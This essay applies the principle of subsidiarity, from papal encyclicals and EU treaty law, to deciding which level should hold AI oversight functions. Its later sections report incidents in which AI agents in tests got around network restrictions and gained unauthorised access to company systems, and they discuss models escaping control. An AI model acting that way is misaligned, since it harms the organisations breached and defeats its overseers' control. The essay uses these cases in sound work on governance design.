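# Subsidiarity and AI oversight: deciding what belongs to firms, states and international bodies

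## What subsidiarity says, in Catholic teaching and in EU law

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot do a job well enough, and should then support rather than replace them. It comes from Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on work, the economy and the state, and several popes have restated it since 1931. The European Union adopted its own version in the Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, and that version legally binds EU institutions.

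AI oversight often raises the question that this principle addresses. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen job applicants, and the system rejects qualified people because of their age. The company that built the system could have tested for that. The city could make local employers commission an audit, and a national regulator could investigate and impose fines. The EU could write one rule for all its member states, or an international body could publish a testing standard for everyone. Each of these is a level, meaning a place where authority over AI can be held. The oversight functions are setting rules, testing, approving, monitoring, enforcing, responding to incidents and giving redress, and different functions can go to different levels. Subsidiarity puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to move a function to a higher level and roughly sets what they have to show, but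 it does not complete the allocation by itself.

### The principle in Catholic teaching

Accounts of subsidiarity usually start with *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI's 1931 letter on the social order. It came forty years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on industrial labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. Pius XI thought individualism had wrecked the guilds and associations that once stood between the person and the state, leaving "virtually only individuals and the State". Catholic writers call such groups intermediate bodies; unions, schools and professional associations are the standard examples. Pius XI thought their loss had also hurt the state, which had taken on all their burdens and was overwhelmed by them.

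In paragraph 79 of the letter, Pius XI first concedes that conditions have changed and that large associations now have to do many things that small ones once did. People who quote the paragraph often leave this out. He still holds that it is unjust to hand to a higher association "what lesser and subordinate organizations can do". The higher body must not take over what smaller groups can manage, and it must help them when they cannot manage. It should "furnish help" to the members of society and "never destroy and absorb them". The duty to help gets less attention, but it gives the principle its name, from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help.

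In paragraph 80 he argued that a government that leaves lesser matters to subordinate groups can do more forcefully the things that belong to it alone, which he listed as "directing, watching, urging, restraining". Modern regulators do most of these things. On this account, a government does not violate subsidiarity merely by supervising AI companies, because supervision is part of its own job. The dispute is over how much of the lower-level work, such as routine testing and day-to-day monitoring, smaller bodies can do.

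Pius XI also opposed leaving the economy to the market. He wanted each industry and profession to govern itself through a body that joined employers and workers, and he wrote that free competition, though useful within limits, "clearly cannot direct economic life". He also described a new system that illustrated how state help could turn into absorption. The state recognised a single syndicate for each trade, banned strikes, and ran the corporations above the syndicates as its own organs. The system was Fascist Italy's, though he did not name the country. He reported that some people feared the state there was "substituting itself for free activity" instead of limiting itself to necessary assistance.

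Sixty years later, John Paul II (1991) set limits on how long and how far a higher authority may step in. Paragraph 48 of *Centesimus Annus*, on the state's role in the economy, allows the state a "substitute function" in exceptional circumstances, when parts of society or business cannot yet cope with a task because they are too weak or "are just getting under way". The state must have urgent reasons that touch the common good. Its intervention must be "as brief as possible", so that it does not permanently take over functions that properly belong to society, and must not enlarge the state's sphere excessively. With the welfare state in mind, he then restated the general rule that a higher community should not interfere in the internal life of a lower one and deprive it of its functions, but should support it in case of need and help coordinate its activity with everyone else's.

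The time limit fits some AI cases better than others. If a government agency tests AI models itself because no competent independent testers exist yet, it is filling in for a sector that is just getting started, and on John Paul II's account it should plan to hand over most of the testing once such testers appear. But a deadline for handing the job back makes little sense for a harm that crosses borders, because a city that cannot stop it today will not be able to stop it in ten years. For such harms, the better guide is the 1931 concession that some tasks have outgrown the small associations that used to perform them.

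The most recent restatement is in Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Paragraph 68 bases subsidiarity on the idea that all people have a calling to take charge of their own lives and to help form society. Institutions must respect and support that responsibility, so higher authorities should not supplant individuals, families, local communities and intermediate bodies, but should protect and coordinate what they do.

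In paragraph 69, Leo XIV writes that "Subsidiarity does not justify the State's disengagement, but rather guides its actions," and that public intervention is necessary so that other social actors can fulfil their mission. In paragraph 70 he adds that people should share in decisions that affect them, at the closest possible level, and should not find that somebody has already decided for them. He also extends the principle to large technology companies, which he treats as a higher level in their own right. A few paragraphs later he warns that subsidiarity cut off from solidarity becomes merely "the protection of particular interests". A company or government that cites subsidiarity as a reason for nobody to regulate AI is therefore ignoring the duty to help, which accompanies the duty not to absorb.

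### From the encyclicals to the treaties

Scholars disagree about how much the EU rule owes to the popes. Katarzyna Granat reports in *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties* that many trace it to *Quadragesimo Anno*, but she thinks Europe might have arrived at a similar idea without the encyclical. German federalism and liberal theories of the state both contain something like it. A 1948 draft of the West German constitution mentioned subsidiarity, but the reference was later dropped, possibly because its religious origins worried some of the drafters. The 1949 constitution kept the structure without the word, since Article 30 leaves state powers with the *Länder*, the German states, unless the constitution provides otherwise. Liberal theory differs from Catholic teaching in that it arguably recognises only the individual and the state, which is the view of society that Pius XI criticised.

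The idea first appeared in the European institutions as a comparison of effectiveness. According to the European Parliament's fact sheet *The principle of subsidiarity*, Parliament adopted a draft treaty on 14 February 1984 under which the union would take on tasks it could perform more effectively than the states acting separately. The Single European Act, signed in 1986, applied a similar criterion to environmental policy alone. Under either wording, a state could lose a task it was doing adequately if the higher level could do it somewhat better.

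Article 3b of the Maastricht Treaty extended the rule to every area outside the Community's exclusive powers. It also added the requirement that the member states be unable to achieve the aim sufficiently themselves. This brought the European rule much closer to the Catholic one, because it now started from what the lower level can do. The British government read the article as protection for the member states. In October 1992 the prime minister told the House of Commons that, wherever the treaty left a choice of level, there would be a presumption in favour of the member state (Hansard, 1992).

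| Text | Where it applied | Must the states fall short? | Must the higher level do better? | Lower levels named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 1984 (never in force) | Powers shared with the states | No | Yes | Member states |
| Single European Act, signed 1986 | Environmental policy | No | Yes | Member states |
| Maastricht Treaty, signed 1992 | All areas outside exclusive powers | Yes | Yes | Member states |
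| Lisbon Treaty, signed 2007 | All areas outside exclusive powers | Yes | Yes | Member states, at central, regional and local level |

Article 3b was short and open to argument, so in December 1992 the heads of state and government met in Edinburgh and agreed how to apply it. In the European Council's *Conclusions of the Presidency* (1992), they described subsidiarity as "a dynamic concept" that can justify expanding Community action when circumstances require it, and cutting it back or ending it when it is no longer justified. They gave three guidelines, joined by "and/or", for when the Community may have grounds to act: the issue has transnational aspects that member states cannot regulate satisfactorily; national action, or Community inaction, would conflict with the treaty or significantly damage member states' interests; or Community action would bring clear benefits because of its scale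 or effects. They added that the wish to present a single European position to outside countries is not in itself a reason for the Community to act internally.

The guidelines came with cuts to proposed EU legislation. By the time of the Edinburgh meeting, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had withdrawn a proposal for compulsory nutritional values on food packaging and two proposals on radio frequencies. It also intended to drop its plans to harmonise vehicle number plates and the regulation of gambling. These measures were minor, but they show the principle stopping legislation before any court or parliament had objected.

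The Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997, turned the Edinburgh approach into a binding protocol. The protocol was a compromise between Germany and the United Kingdom, which wanted subsidiarity in the treaties, and France and some southern states, which wanted it only in the preamble. Granat finds that the protocol was less clear than Edinburgh on two points. It dropped the "and/or", which left it uncertain whether a proposal had to meet one guideline or all three. It also repeated the advice on choosing lighter forms of law without linking it to any particular principle, so the distinction between subsidiarity and proportionality began to blur.

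The Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007, produced the present text, Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which added the reference to regional and local levels. Protocol No 2, which replaced the Amsterdam protocol, gave national parliaments a formal procedure for objecting to proposals. The Commission must consult widely before it proposes a law, except in cases of exceptional urgency, and every draft law needs a detailed statement on subsidiarity. At Edinburgh the leaders had asked for "qualitative or, wherever possible, quantitative indicators" for both halves of the test. Protocol No 2, like the Amsterdam protocol, requires indicators only for the conclusion that the EU would do better. The claim that the member states fall short therefore needs less evidence, which is a weakness because the lower level's protection depends on that claim.

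### The parts of Article 5(3)

The European Parliament lists three preconditions for EU action under the article, and all three must hold.

Subsidiarity applies only outside the EU's exclusive competence, because within it the level of action is already settled. Exclusive areas are few. The European Committee of the Regions' *Practical guide on monitoring compliance with the subsidiarity principle* (2024) lists the customs union, the competition rules that the internal market needs, monetary policy for the euro countries, the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy, trade policy, and some international agreements. Subsidiarity applies to shared areas such as the internal market, consumer protection and transport, where both the EU and the member states may legislate.

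Under the next test, insufficiency, the EU may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves. The treaty leaves open how many states have to fail. On one reading, an official has to assess what each state can do alone; on another, it is enough that one or more states lack the means. Granat shows that the two readings often lead to the same result in practice. Her example is a Commission proposal on criminal trials that aimed to set "common minimum rules" on the presumption of innocence. If a single state failed to adopt those standards, there would be no common minimum, so the proposal passed the test, mostly because of how its objective was worded. The same would be true of an AI rule. If the stated aim is a common European safety test for hiring software, the states can never achieve it separately, but if the aim is hiring software that does not discriminate,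 they might. Anyone checking a subsidiarity claim should therefore look first at how its author has phrased the goal.

Under the added-value test, the EU must be able to achieve the aim better "by reason of the scale or effects" of the action. The advantage has to come from the size of the action or the reach of its consequences, so greater enthusiasm or better drafting in Brussels would not count. The Commission's checklist, which the European Committee of the Regions reproduces, includes questions about economies of scale and whether EU action has clear benefits. Granat notes that such benefits are hard to quantify, so this part of the analysis often ends in a political judgment.

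Granat sets out a reading in which an official compares the levels only after finding that the states fall short, and the comparison includes the option of no EU action. So showing that the EU would do a better job is not enough if national authorities are already doing an adequate one. Passing both tests permits the EU to act but does not explicitly oblige it to.

### Conferral and proportionality

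People often confuse subsidiarity with two other principles in Article 5. Conferral means that the EU has only the powers its treaties give it, and proportionality means that a measure must not go further than its aim requires. The Edinburgh leaders treated the three as distinct legal concepts in their *Overall approach to the application by the Council of the subsidiarity principle*, and summed up conferral as "national powers are the rule and the Community's the exception".

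Suppose the Commission proposes that every developer of hiring software like the earlier example must test it for age discrimination before selling it anywhere in the EU. Under conferral, the EU can legislate on this only if a treaty article lets it, however useful the proposal would be. If it has that power, subsidiarity allows it to act only if national laws could not deal with the problem well enough and one EU law would do better. Proportionality limits the content of the law. If a test before sale would solve the problem, a ban on all automated screening goes too far, even if the EU is plainly the right level to act.

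The Commission's 1992 review illustrates the difference between subsidiarity and proportionality. It withdrew the nutrition proposal because Community action was not fully warranted. It kept its proposal on the labelling of shoes but planned to rewrite it as general principles, because the draft was too detailed for its purpose. Some scholars argue that proportionality has absorbed much of subsidiarity, since the question of who should act is difficult to separate from the question of how. The distinction is still useful to someone assigning an oversight power, because a complaint that a rule is too heavy calls for a lighter rule, not the same rule at the national level.

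### What the treaty rule leaves out

EU law states subsidiarity in a text that officials can apply and obliges the EU to give reasons, but it leaves out much of the Catholic principle.

The treaty rule, Article 5(3), covers only public authorities. The popes were writing about families, associations, professions and businesses, and about society as a whole, which they saw as made up of groups that can do things for themselves. Article 5(3) therefore doesn't help decide whether a medical association or a hospital should check a diagnostic AI system before a ministry does.

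The reason for the rule changed too. For Leo XIV, people should keep their responsibilities because exercising them is part of human dignity, and this would carry some weight even where a distant authority was more efficient. The treaty tests are mainly about achieving objectives, though the Maastricht Treaty also called for decisions "as closely as possible to the citizen", and Granat cites legal scholars who read the insufficiency test as protecting a state's sense of self-government as well as its legal effectiveness. Even so, Commission officials filling in a subsidiarity statement have to write about scale, effects and indicators, and are not asked about dignity.

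EU law keeps only a weakened form of the duty to help. In Catholic teaching, a higher body does wrong if it watches a lower one fail and does nothing, whereas the treaty lets the EU choose whether to act. Some of the older idea remains in the Edinburgh guidance on proportionality, where the leaders preferred that the Community coordinate and support national action when that would suffice. John Paul II's time limit is weaker still in EU law. Once the EU legislates in a shared area, the states may act only to the extent that it has not, and according to the European Parliament this lasts until the EU decides to stop.

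The treaty rule is therefore of limited help with the hiring software. Article 5(3) covers the city, the national regulator and the EU. It does not cover the developer, because the developer is a private company, or the international body, because the treaty governs only the EU's own action. For those two there is no binding text to apply, only the older principle, and whoever applies it will have to supply the tests.

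## Why lower levels get the first claim, and when they should not

The Catholic and European versions of subsidiarity both require the higher authority to justify its involvement. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch (2016), in *Subsidiarity in Global Governance*, call this a "rebuttable presumption for the local". How much this presumption protects lower levels depends on what counts as a good enough reason to rebut it. Powers move up easily if any gain in efficiency is enough, but hardly at all if the reason must be very strong.

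The presumption in favour of lower levels needs a defence because there are other ways to allocate power. The political philosopher Andreas Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, mentions several. A constitution can list who holds which power, or it can leave every unlisted power with the centre. Another rule gives each decision to the people it affects, wherever they live.

### The case for starting low

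People have an interest in controlling the institutions that shape their lives and how fast those institutions change. This argument from self-government works well for decisions about using AI. When a school district decides whether teachers may use AI to mark essays, the parents and teachers there will live with the result and can attend the meeting. The argument works badly for decisions about building the most capable models, because the residents of any one town are a tiny share of the people affected. A philosophical assessment of subsidiarity published by E-International Relations also warns that citizens may gain a say in their village while elites and experts make the more important decisions elsewhere.

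Lower levels may also know more. *Divide and Rule Better*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, defends subsidiarity on grounds of knowledge and places power by default with the lowest competent unit. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (Ostrom 2009) gives a good example. Canada's fisheries department had a model of how northern cod stocks recover. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland questioned the model and predicted a collapse, but the government assured them that the model was correct. The stock collapsed in 1992.

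A hospital can see how its doctors use an AI diagnostic system and which patients the system misdiagnoses, but it usually cannot see how the developer trained the underlying model or how the system behaves in other hospitals. Local knowledge is therefore a much stronger reason for local monitoring than for local testing of models.

Leaving power at lower levels also allows experiment. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (2015) counts experimentation and learning among the chief benefits of having many decision-making centres. If one city makes employers audit their hiring software and its neighbour only makes them disclose that they use it, someone can compare the results after a few years. But somebody has to pay for the comparison, and people must be able to recover from the experiments that fail.

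Finally, dividing power among many bodies makes it harder for any one of them to abuse it. A single agency that approved every AI model would have great control over what people can build and read. The assessment from E-International Relations finds this argument convincing but not very strong, since other safeguards might protect liberty better and a good enough reason can override the presumption in favor of lower levels. Dividing power also does little to check concentrated corporate power, which a small government may be unable to balance alone.

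These reasons apply to different functions, and sometimes they conflict. Da Silva (2023), in *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, concludes that subsidiarity alone settles little and that the allocation depends mainly on how the underlying interests are balanced. Someone assigning an oversight power should therefore ask which of these reasons applies to it.

### Rival versions, rival answers

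Supporters of subsidiarity have disagreed for centuries about why lower levels should get the first claim. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) compares five traditions, roughly in order of how much authority they leave to the smaller units.

| Version | Why the smaller unit comes first | Who can decide or block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
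| Althusius, an early Calvinist theorist of federalism | Communities support their members and form the state by covenant | Every unit has to agree | Sets no clear standard for how units treat their members |
| American confederalists | Central power tends towards tyranny | Units hold vetoes, or the centre needs a very large majority | Overlooks local tyranny and failures to act together |
| Economic federalism | The people who benefit from a public good should control it and pay for it | No vetoes; the centre can overrule free riders | Covers only public goods and ignores unfair starting points |
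| Catholic personalism | People develop by acting for themselves and with others | No vetoes; the centre may interpret the principle | Relies on a contested view of the good life |
| Liberal contractualism | People have an interest in shaping their institutions and avoiding domination | Veto, vote or voice, depending on the likely effects | Other arrangements could serve the same interests |

The differences matter in practice when a unit can act but doesn't want to. Suppose a state could enforce safety rules on the AI developers in its territory but declines because it wants their investment. On Althusius's account, its neighbours can do little except persuade it, and a confederalist would let it veto a common rule. An economic federalist would overrule it if it were free riding on everyone else's caution. The Catholic version would go further and oblige the centre to step in once the public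 good was under threat. A contractualist would judge each arrangement by its effects on individuals and might choose any of them. All five can claim to be applying subsidiarity, so appealing to the principle doesn't settle whether the state may refuse.

In his 2025 book, Follesdal sorts a longer list of theories by whether they protect the immunity of the local unit or promote the interests of persons. He finds the second kind easier to justify, because they take account of how a local authority treats the people under it. But these theories give weaker support to the presumption in favor of local authority, so if he is right, that presumption is easier to rebut under the most defensible version of subsidiarity.

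Another problem is who applies the test. *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity* points to a circularity in the principle. Subsidiarity is supposed to respect local bodies' own decisions, yet it relies on an outside standard for when they may decide and assumes that this standard is neutral. A city and a national ministry may well define success differently, and the definition can determine which level gets authority, just as the stated aim of an EU proposal can.

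### Why should the smaller majority win?

The American political theorist Trevor Latimer rejects the presumption in favor of lower levels. His book *Small Isn't Beautiful* attacks localism, which he defines as giving priority to local decisions, and America magazine quotes his view that its drawbacks are "endemic". He accepts local decisions in some cases, as he told Matt Stewart (2024) in *Small Isn’t Beautiful?*, but he objects to giving them priority.

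His critique is awkward for anyone who believes in equal votes. Suppose a town votes 6,000 to 4,000 to let its police use face recognition, while 60% of the country wants to ban it. If the town gets its way, 6,000 people have outvoted millions, and it isn't obvious why living close together should entitle them to that.

The best reply is probably the one the constitutional lawyer N. W. Barber gives in *The Limits of Subsidiarity*. A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because someone has to define the electorate first. When a region wants to secede, a vote in the region and a vote in the whole country may give opposite answers, and choosing between the two electorates by majority would require having already chosen one. Barber thinks subsidiarity solves this problem by drawing democratic units so that the people a decision affects can take part in it.

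This answers Latimer on one point, because the national majority has no automatic right to prevail either. But it doesn't restore a general preference for smaller units, and Barber doubts that the moral claims of smaller groups should always come first. If the police cameras mainly affect the town's residents, his criterion favours the town. For a model used worldwide, it favours a very large unit, which conflicts with his requirement that people really engage with the unit and with each other through it. He thinks a person can manage three or four such units at most. The world has no working electorate, so an international AI body would have to get its legitimacy from its member states.

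A second objection is that local majorities oppress minorities. James Madison argued in 1787 that a smaller society has fewer parties and interests, so a majority can form and carry out its plans more easily. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli describe how apartheid's defenders drew on the Althusian tradition to justify the black "homelands". This perverted the tradition, since the government created the homelands itself and forced people into them, but the theory provided few grounds for objecting.

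Defenders of localism reply that central governments oppress people too, and on a larger scale. When Stewart put this to Latimer, Latimer said he saw symmetry between local and central oppression. He quoted Franklin Roosevelt's remark that people had often preferred "the master far away" to the cruelty of a smaller one nearby. Calling the two symmetrical seems too strong, because leaving a town is usually easier than leaving a country. But poorer residents often can't do either, and a right to move is little use to someone whom an algorithm has already cut off from benefits.

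A better answer is to separate running AI systems from judging complaints about them. A city can choose and run its own systems, while people who think those systems have wronged them can appeal to a court or agency outside the city. The city keeps most of its self-government, and the local majority doesn't judge its own conduct. This arrangement fits the person-promoting versions of subsidiarity well but the immunity-protecting ones badly.

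The last objection concerns capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The Underground Thomist, a natural-law writer, accepts Madison's point that local elites tend to be more uniform, and concludes that a government a little further away may sometimes listen better to ordinary people. Barber warns that very small states can fall under the control of powerful private actors. An AI developer that offers a poor region a large data centre has leverage over the region's regulator.

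National governments are also vulnerable to capture. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that governments depend on the AI companies they regulate for their own operations, and in some cases for investment and taxes. If a central regulator is captured, it also fails everyone at once. Shared expert staff and independent funding could remove much of a small regulator's weakness without taking away its powers, which is the kind of help Pius XI had in mind. So the risk of capture is a reason to help small regulators first and replace them only if help doesn't work, provided there is time to find out.

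### When there may be no time to let lower levels fail

Some AI risks may leave no chance to correct a mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people have meaningful control over an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand. They add that each AI company can slow its own work but not the others', and that the same is true of countries.

An incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how late a failure can come to light. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in its internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The incident is not evidence of irreversible harm, but the people closest to the facts took about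 two months to recognise the problem. A higher authority waiting for proof that they had failed would have waited at least as long.

The precautionary principle is the usual argument for acting earlier. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment held that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle's most controversial feature, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, is that it reverses the burden of proof. In strong versions, whoever creates a risk has to show that it is acceptable.

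Precaution puts the burden of proof on a company that wants to release a model, while subsidiarity puts it on a government that wants to take over a power. A state can therefore require every developer in its territory to prove safety without handing any power to a higher level. Precaution supports moving the power up only if the state's own failure would also harm people elsewhere, or if the state can't regulate the developer at all. Reversing the subsidiarity burden would then let the lower level keep the power only if it could show that it would prevent the harm in time.

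The main reply is that a central mistake binds everyone and is hard to undo. The cod collapse was one such mistake, and Ostrom gives others. The EU set a 2007 quota for eastern Baltic cod even though its scientific advisers had urged it to allow no fishing that year. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, companies could earn credits for avoiding emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas used in refrigeration, so manufacturers began producing the gas in order to offset it. Payments passed €4.7 billion for reductions that should have cost about €100 million. A worldwide AI safety test with a loophole could go wrong in the same way, because every developer would learn to exploit it.

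So precaution can be a reason to choose either level. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the principle's strong form "literally paralyzing", because doing nothing, regulating strictly and everything in between all create risks. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, defends a narrower version, in which regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent a harm later if it is irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is.

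A temporary power to halt the training or release of a model is an option of this kind. If the central body halts a safe model, people get it some months late. That may be a serious loss, particularly in medicine, but it ends when the halt does. A sole power to approve models is much more dangerous, because if the body wrongly approves one, nobody at a lower level can stop it. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports letting a central body halt models temporarily, but gives little support to making it the only body that can approve them.

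### Several centres at once

Subsidiarity usually assigns a task to one level. Elinor Ostrom proposed that several levels should work on climate change at once, which she called a polycentric approach. The underlying thesis, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, is that multiple overlapping centres of authority can effectively manage a complex system that others would put under a single centre.

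The standard theory of collective action predicts that nobody will cut emissions until an outside authority makes them, since everyone enjoys a stable climate whether or not they cut their own emissions. Ostrom and two colleagues reviewed field studies and laboratory experiments on shared natural resources. They found plenty of free riding, but also a surprising amount of cooperation, and many small and medium-sized groups had worked out their own rules. Cutting emissions also brings some local benefits. Ostrom accepted that the world needs global policies, but thought it unreasonable to wait for governments to agree on them before doing anything else.

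Ostrom identifies several problems with polycentric systems. Industry can move to places with weaker rules, governments can free ride, and inconsistent policies can make it unprofitable to develop better technology. Certification can also be poor. In a study of 93 carbon projects, most of the consultants who validated them lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each case. AI auditing could easily have the same problem if demand for auditors grows faster than the number of competent ones.

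*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) divides AI oversight by function. Developers test and document their models, and the organisations that use them monitor what happens locally. Regulators handle standards, liability and enforcement, and the public criticises and applies pressure. Such a system depends on these groups sharing information. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, the rival developer Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

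The comparison with climate change fails if a single AI developer could cause an irreversible harm by itself. Careful oversight of all the others might then do nothing to prevent it, whereas every tonne of carbon that a city avoids helps a little, whatever other cities do.

Overlap can still help if each centre has the power to stop something. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, the controllers ask every station in turn, and one "no-go" holds the rocket. This makes it less likely that everyone misses a danger, but it causes more false alarms. If the centres can only warn, each may assume that another will act. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe frontier AI today in roughly this way, with independent evaluators who can look and warn but can't stop anything, and governments that can regulate only within their borders. Polycentric oversight suits monitoring, testing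 and policy experiments, but an emergency stop needs at least one named body responsible for using it.

### A rule for setting the burden

Anyone who wants to move an AI oversight power to a higher level should normally have to show that lower levels can't do the job well enough, even with help, and that the higher level would do it better. Redress is an exception, because people who claim that a lower authority has mistreated them should be able to appeal to a higher one without first proving that the lower one fails in general.

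The burden should reverse, so that the lower level has to show it can prevent the harm, only when all of these conditions hold:

- Nobody could repair the harm after it happened.
- A failure in one jurisdiction would seriously harm people outside it.
- The first clear proof of failure would probably come too late to act on.
- The higher level is asking only for a power to stop or delay, which expires unless renewed and leaves lower levels free to impose stops of their own.

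The last condition, which guards against the central mistake, resembles the limits Rost (2026) proposes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* for a very different case, in which a superintelligent AI would hold public authority. Rost wants any higher authority's scope to be proportionate to what lower levels cannot do, with mechanisms to stop it from growing. Rost also requires that lower levels have demonstrably fallen short. That requirement is too strict for irreversible harms, where a well-supported forecast of failure has to be enough.

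The lower level must also have a fair chance of keeping the power. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a standard of evidence for AI companies that would work for governments too: a named person with authority to decide, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A state that meets this standard and shows that its stop works quickly enough should keep the power.

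When hiring software rejects older applicants, an employer can reconsider them or pay compensation, and cities can learn from each other's audits, so the burden of proof stays on whoever wants a single higher rule. A training run for a model that might escape its developer's control is different. Once copies had spread, they might be impossible to recall and would not stay in one country, and the escape itself might be the first clear sign of trouble. The developer's home state should therefore have to show that it can halt the run in time. If it can't show this, a higher body has a good claim to a temporary power to halt the run, and the state should keep its own power to do so.

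## Testing which level an AI risk needs

Anyone who wants to move an oversight power to a higher level normally has to justify the move, so officials need a way to tell a good case from a bad one. In *How to Sharpen a Dull Sword*, Ritzer, Ruttloff and Linhart (2006) set out the three questions EU lawyers ask: whether the EU "can" act (conferral), "if" it should (subsidiarity) and "how" (proportionality). They also find the insufficiency and added-value tests vague and open to political argument. The procedure below adds two steps before those tests and two after them, and uses some economics to make the tests more definite.

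1. State the harm that oversight should prevent, without naming a level.
2. Split the oversight into functions.
3. Apply the insufficiency test to each function. Do the lower authorities have the will, expertise, access and legal reach to perform it?
4. Apply the added-value test. Would a higher level perform it better because of scale or effects?
5. Choose the lightest intervention that would be enough.
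6. Set a date for reviewing the decision.

The official repeats steps 3 and 4 level by level, starting from the bottom, so different functions can end up at different levels.

### Describing the harm and dividing the work

A useful statement of the harm covers who suffers, what causes it and how bad it is, as in "Hiring software rejects qualified people because of their age." The lack of a common European test is a missing remedy, not a harm. The statement should still include facts about place. If criminals in one country use a model from another, the official should record that without yet concluding who ought to act.

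The next step is to split oversight into functions. In voice-cloning fraud, for example, a caller uses AI to imitate a relative and asks for money. The caller, the software company and the victim may be in three different countries. A technical standard for marking synthetic audio has to work wherever the audio travels, so it may need an international rule. Fining a company that ignores the standard takes investigators and courts, which national governments already have. The victim needs a bank or small-claims court that will handle the complaint quickly, usually one close to home.

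People who argue about "AI regulation" as a single thing tend to lose these distinctions. When someone shows that the audio standard has to be international, for example, they tend to assume that enforcement does too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophes, treats international coordination as support for several functions, including evaluation, authorisation, monitoring and incident response. It adds that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, as long as somebody watches for gaps where development and use cross borders.

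Splitting the work has a drawback, because the functions depend on each other. If an international body writes the audio standard and local courts hear the complaints, that body may never find out that criminals have learned to remove the markings. Whenever the work is split, the institutions involved therefore need a duty to pass information to each other.

### Why a lower level might fall short

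A lower authority can fall short in four ways, and they need different remedies. If a regulator lacks expertise, a bigger one can lend it staff. If it has experts but the developer won't let them examine the model, it needs a legal right of access. It may still lack legal reach, because that right is hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in the territory. Reach also depends partly on market size, since a regulator can threaten to ban a foreign company's product from a large market, but the company may just leave a small one.

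Lack of will is harder to judge. A parliament may refuse to regulate because most of the harm occurs abroad, or because its own voters bear the harm and have chosen to accept it. A higher authority has a good reason to overrule the parliament in the first case but not in the second, because the first involves spillovers, which are harms or benefits that fall outside the jurisdiction whose decision caused them.

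In an illustrative case with ten jurisdictions, a safety rule for AI developers would cost the jurisdiction that adopts it 30 and prevent harm of 100 that would otherwise fall evenly on all ten. That jurisdiction's share of the benefit is 10, so it would lose 20 by acting. It therefore does nothing, even though the ten together would gain 70. If all ten face the same choice, none adopts the rule, although each would pay 30 and avoid harm of 100 if they all did.

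Suppose, again for illustration, that a rule on AI in classrooms also costs 30 and prevents harm of 100, but that 95 of the 100 would fall within the jurisdiction itself. The jurisdiction gains 65 by acting, so it has reason to act. If it doesn't, spillovers cannot be the explanation. Its officials may have misjudged the harm or listened too much to the software industry, or its parents may value the software more than parents elsewhere do. None of this shows that classroom rules need to be set at a higher level, though a higher body could usefully publish the evidence.

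Drawing on cases like these, the economist Wallace Oates (2002) recommends in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* that a public service be placed at the lowest level of government whose territory includes both its benefits and its costs. He calls this only a guideline, because a service that is local in one country may be national in another.

Real harms rarely fall evenly, and that can change which level a risk needs. If one of the ten jurisdictions stood to suffer 40 of the 100, it would gain 10 by adopting the rule alone, and the other nine would benefit without contributing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) discusses this possibility using the term "privileged group", which economists apply to actors with enough resources and interest to provide a public good whatever others do. A great power might set AI safety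 standards for its own benefit and protect everyone else too. But the paper also warns that great powers acting separately may drive each other into a race, which would cancel some of the benefit.

Jurisdictions can also bargain. In the ten-way example, the other nine would gain 90 from the rule, so they could pay the tenth more than the 20 it would lose and still come out ahead, though each of the nine has a reason to let the other eight pay. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe a model in which communities make voluntary payments to one another and provide the right amount of public goods without a central authority. They think such results may be exceptions to the general view that spillovers lead to inefficiency.

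A jurisdiction may also hold back from regulating because it fears losing investment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists competitive pressure between states among the main reasons researchers recommend international agreements over domestic regulation. Such pressure could cause a "race to the bottom", but Oates found surprisingly little evidence of one. A handful of studies looked for a race after the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the American states in the 1980s. None found a drop in spending on pollution control or in environmental quality, and if anything there were signs of a race to the top. Another study simulated regional governments competing for mobile capital and usually put the losses at around three cents per dollar of revenue. The losses shrank, and soon became gains, once the model included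 officials who prefer larger budgets.

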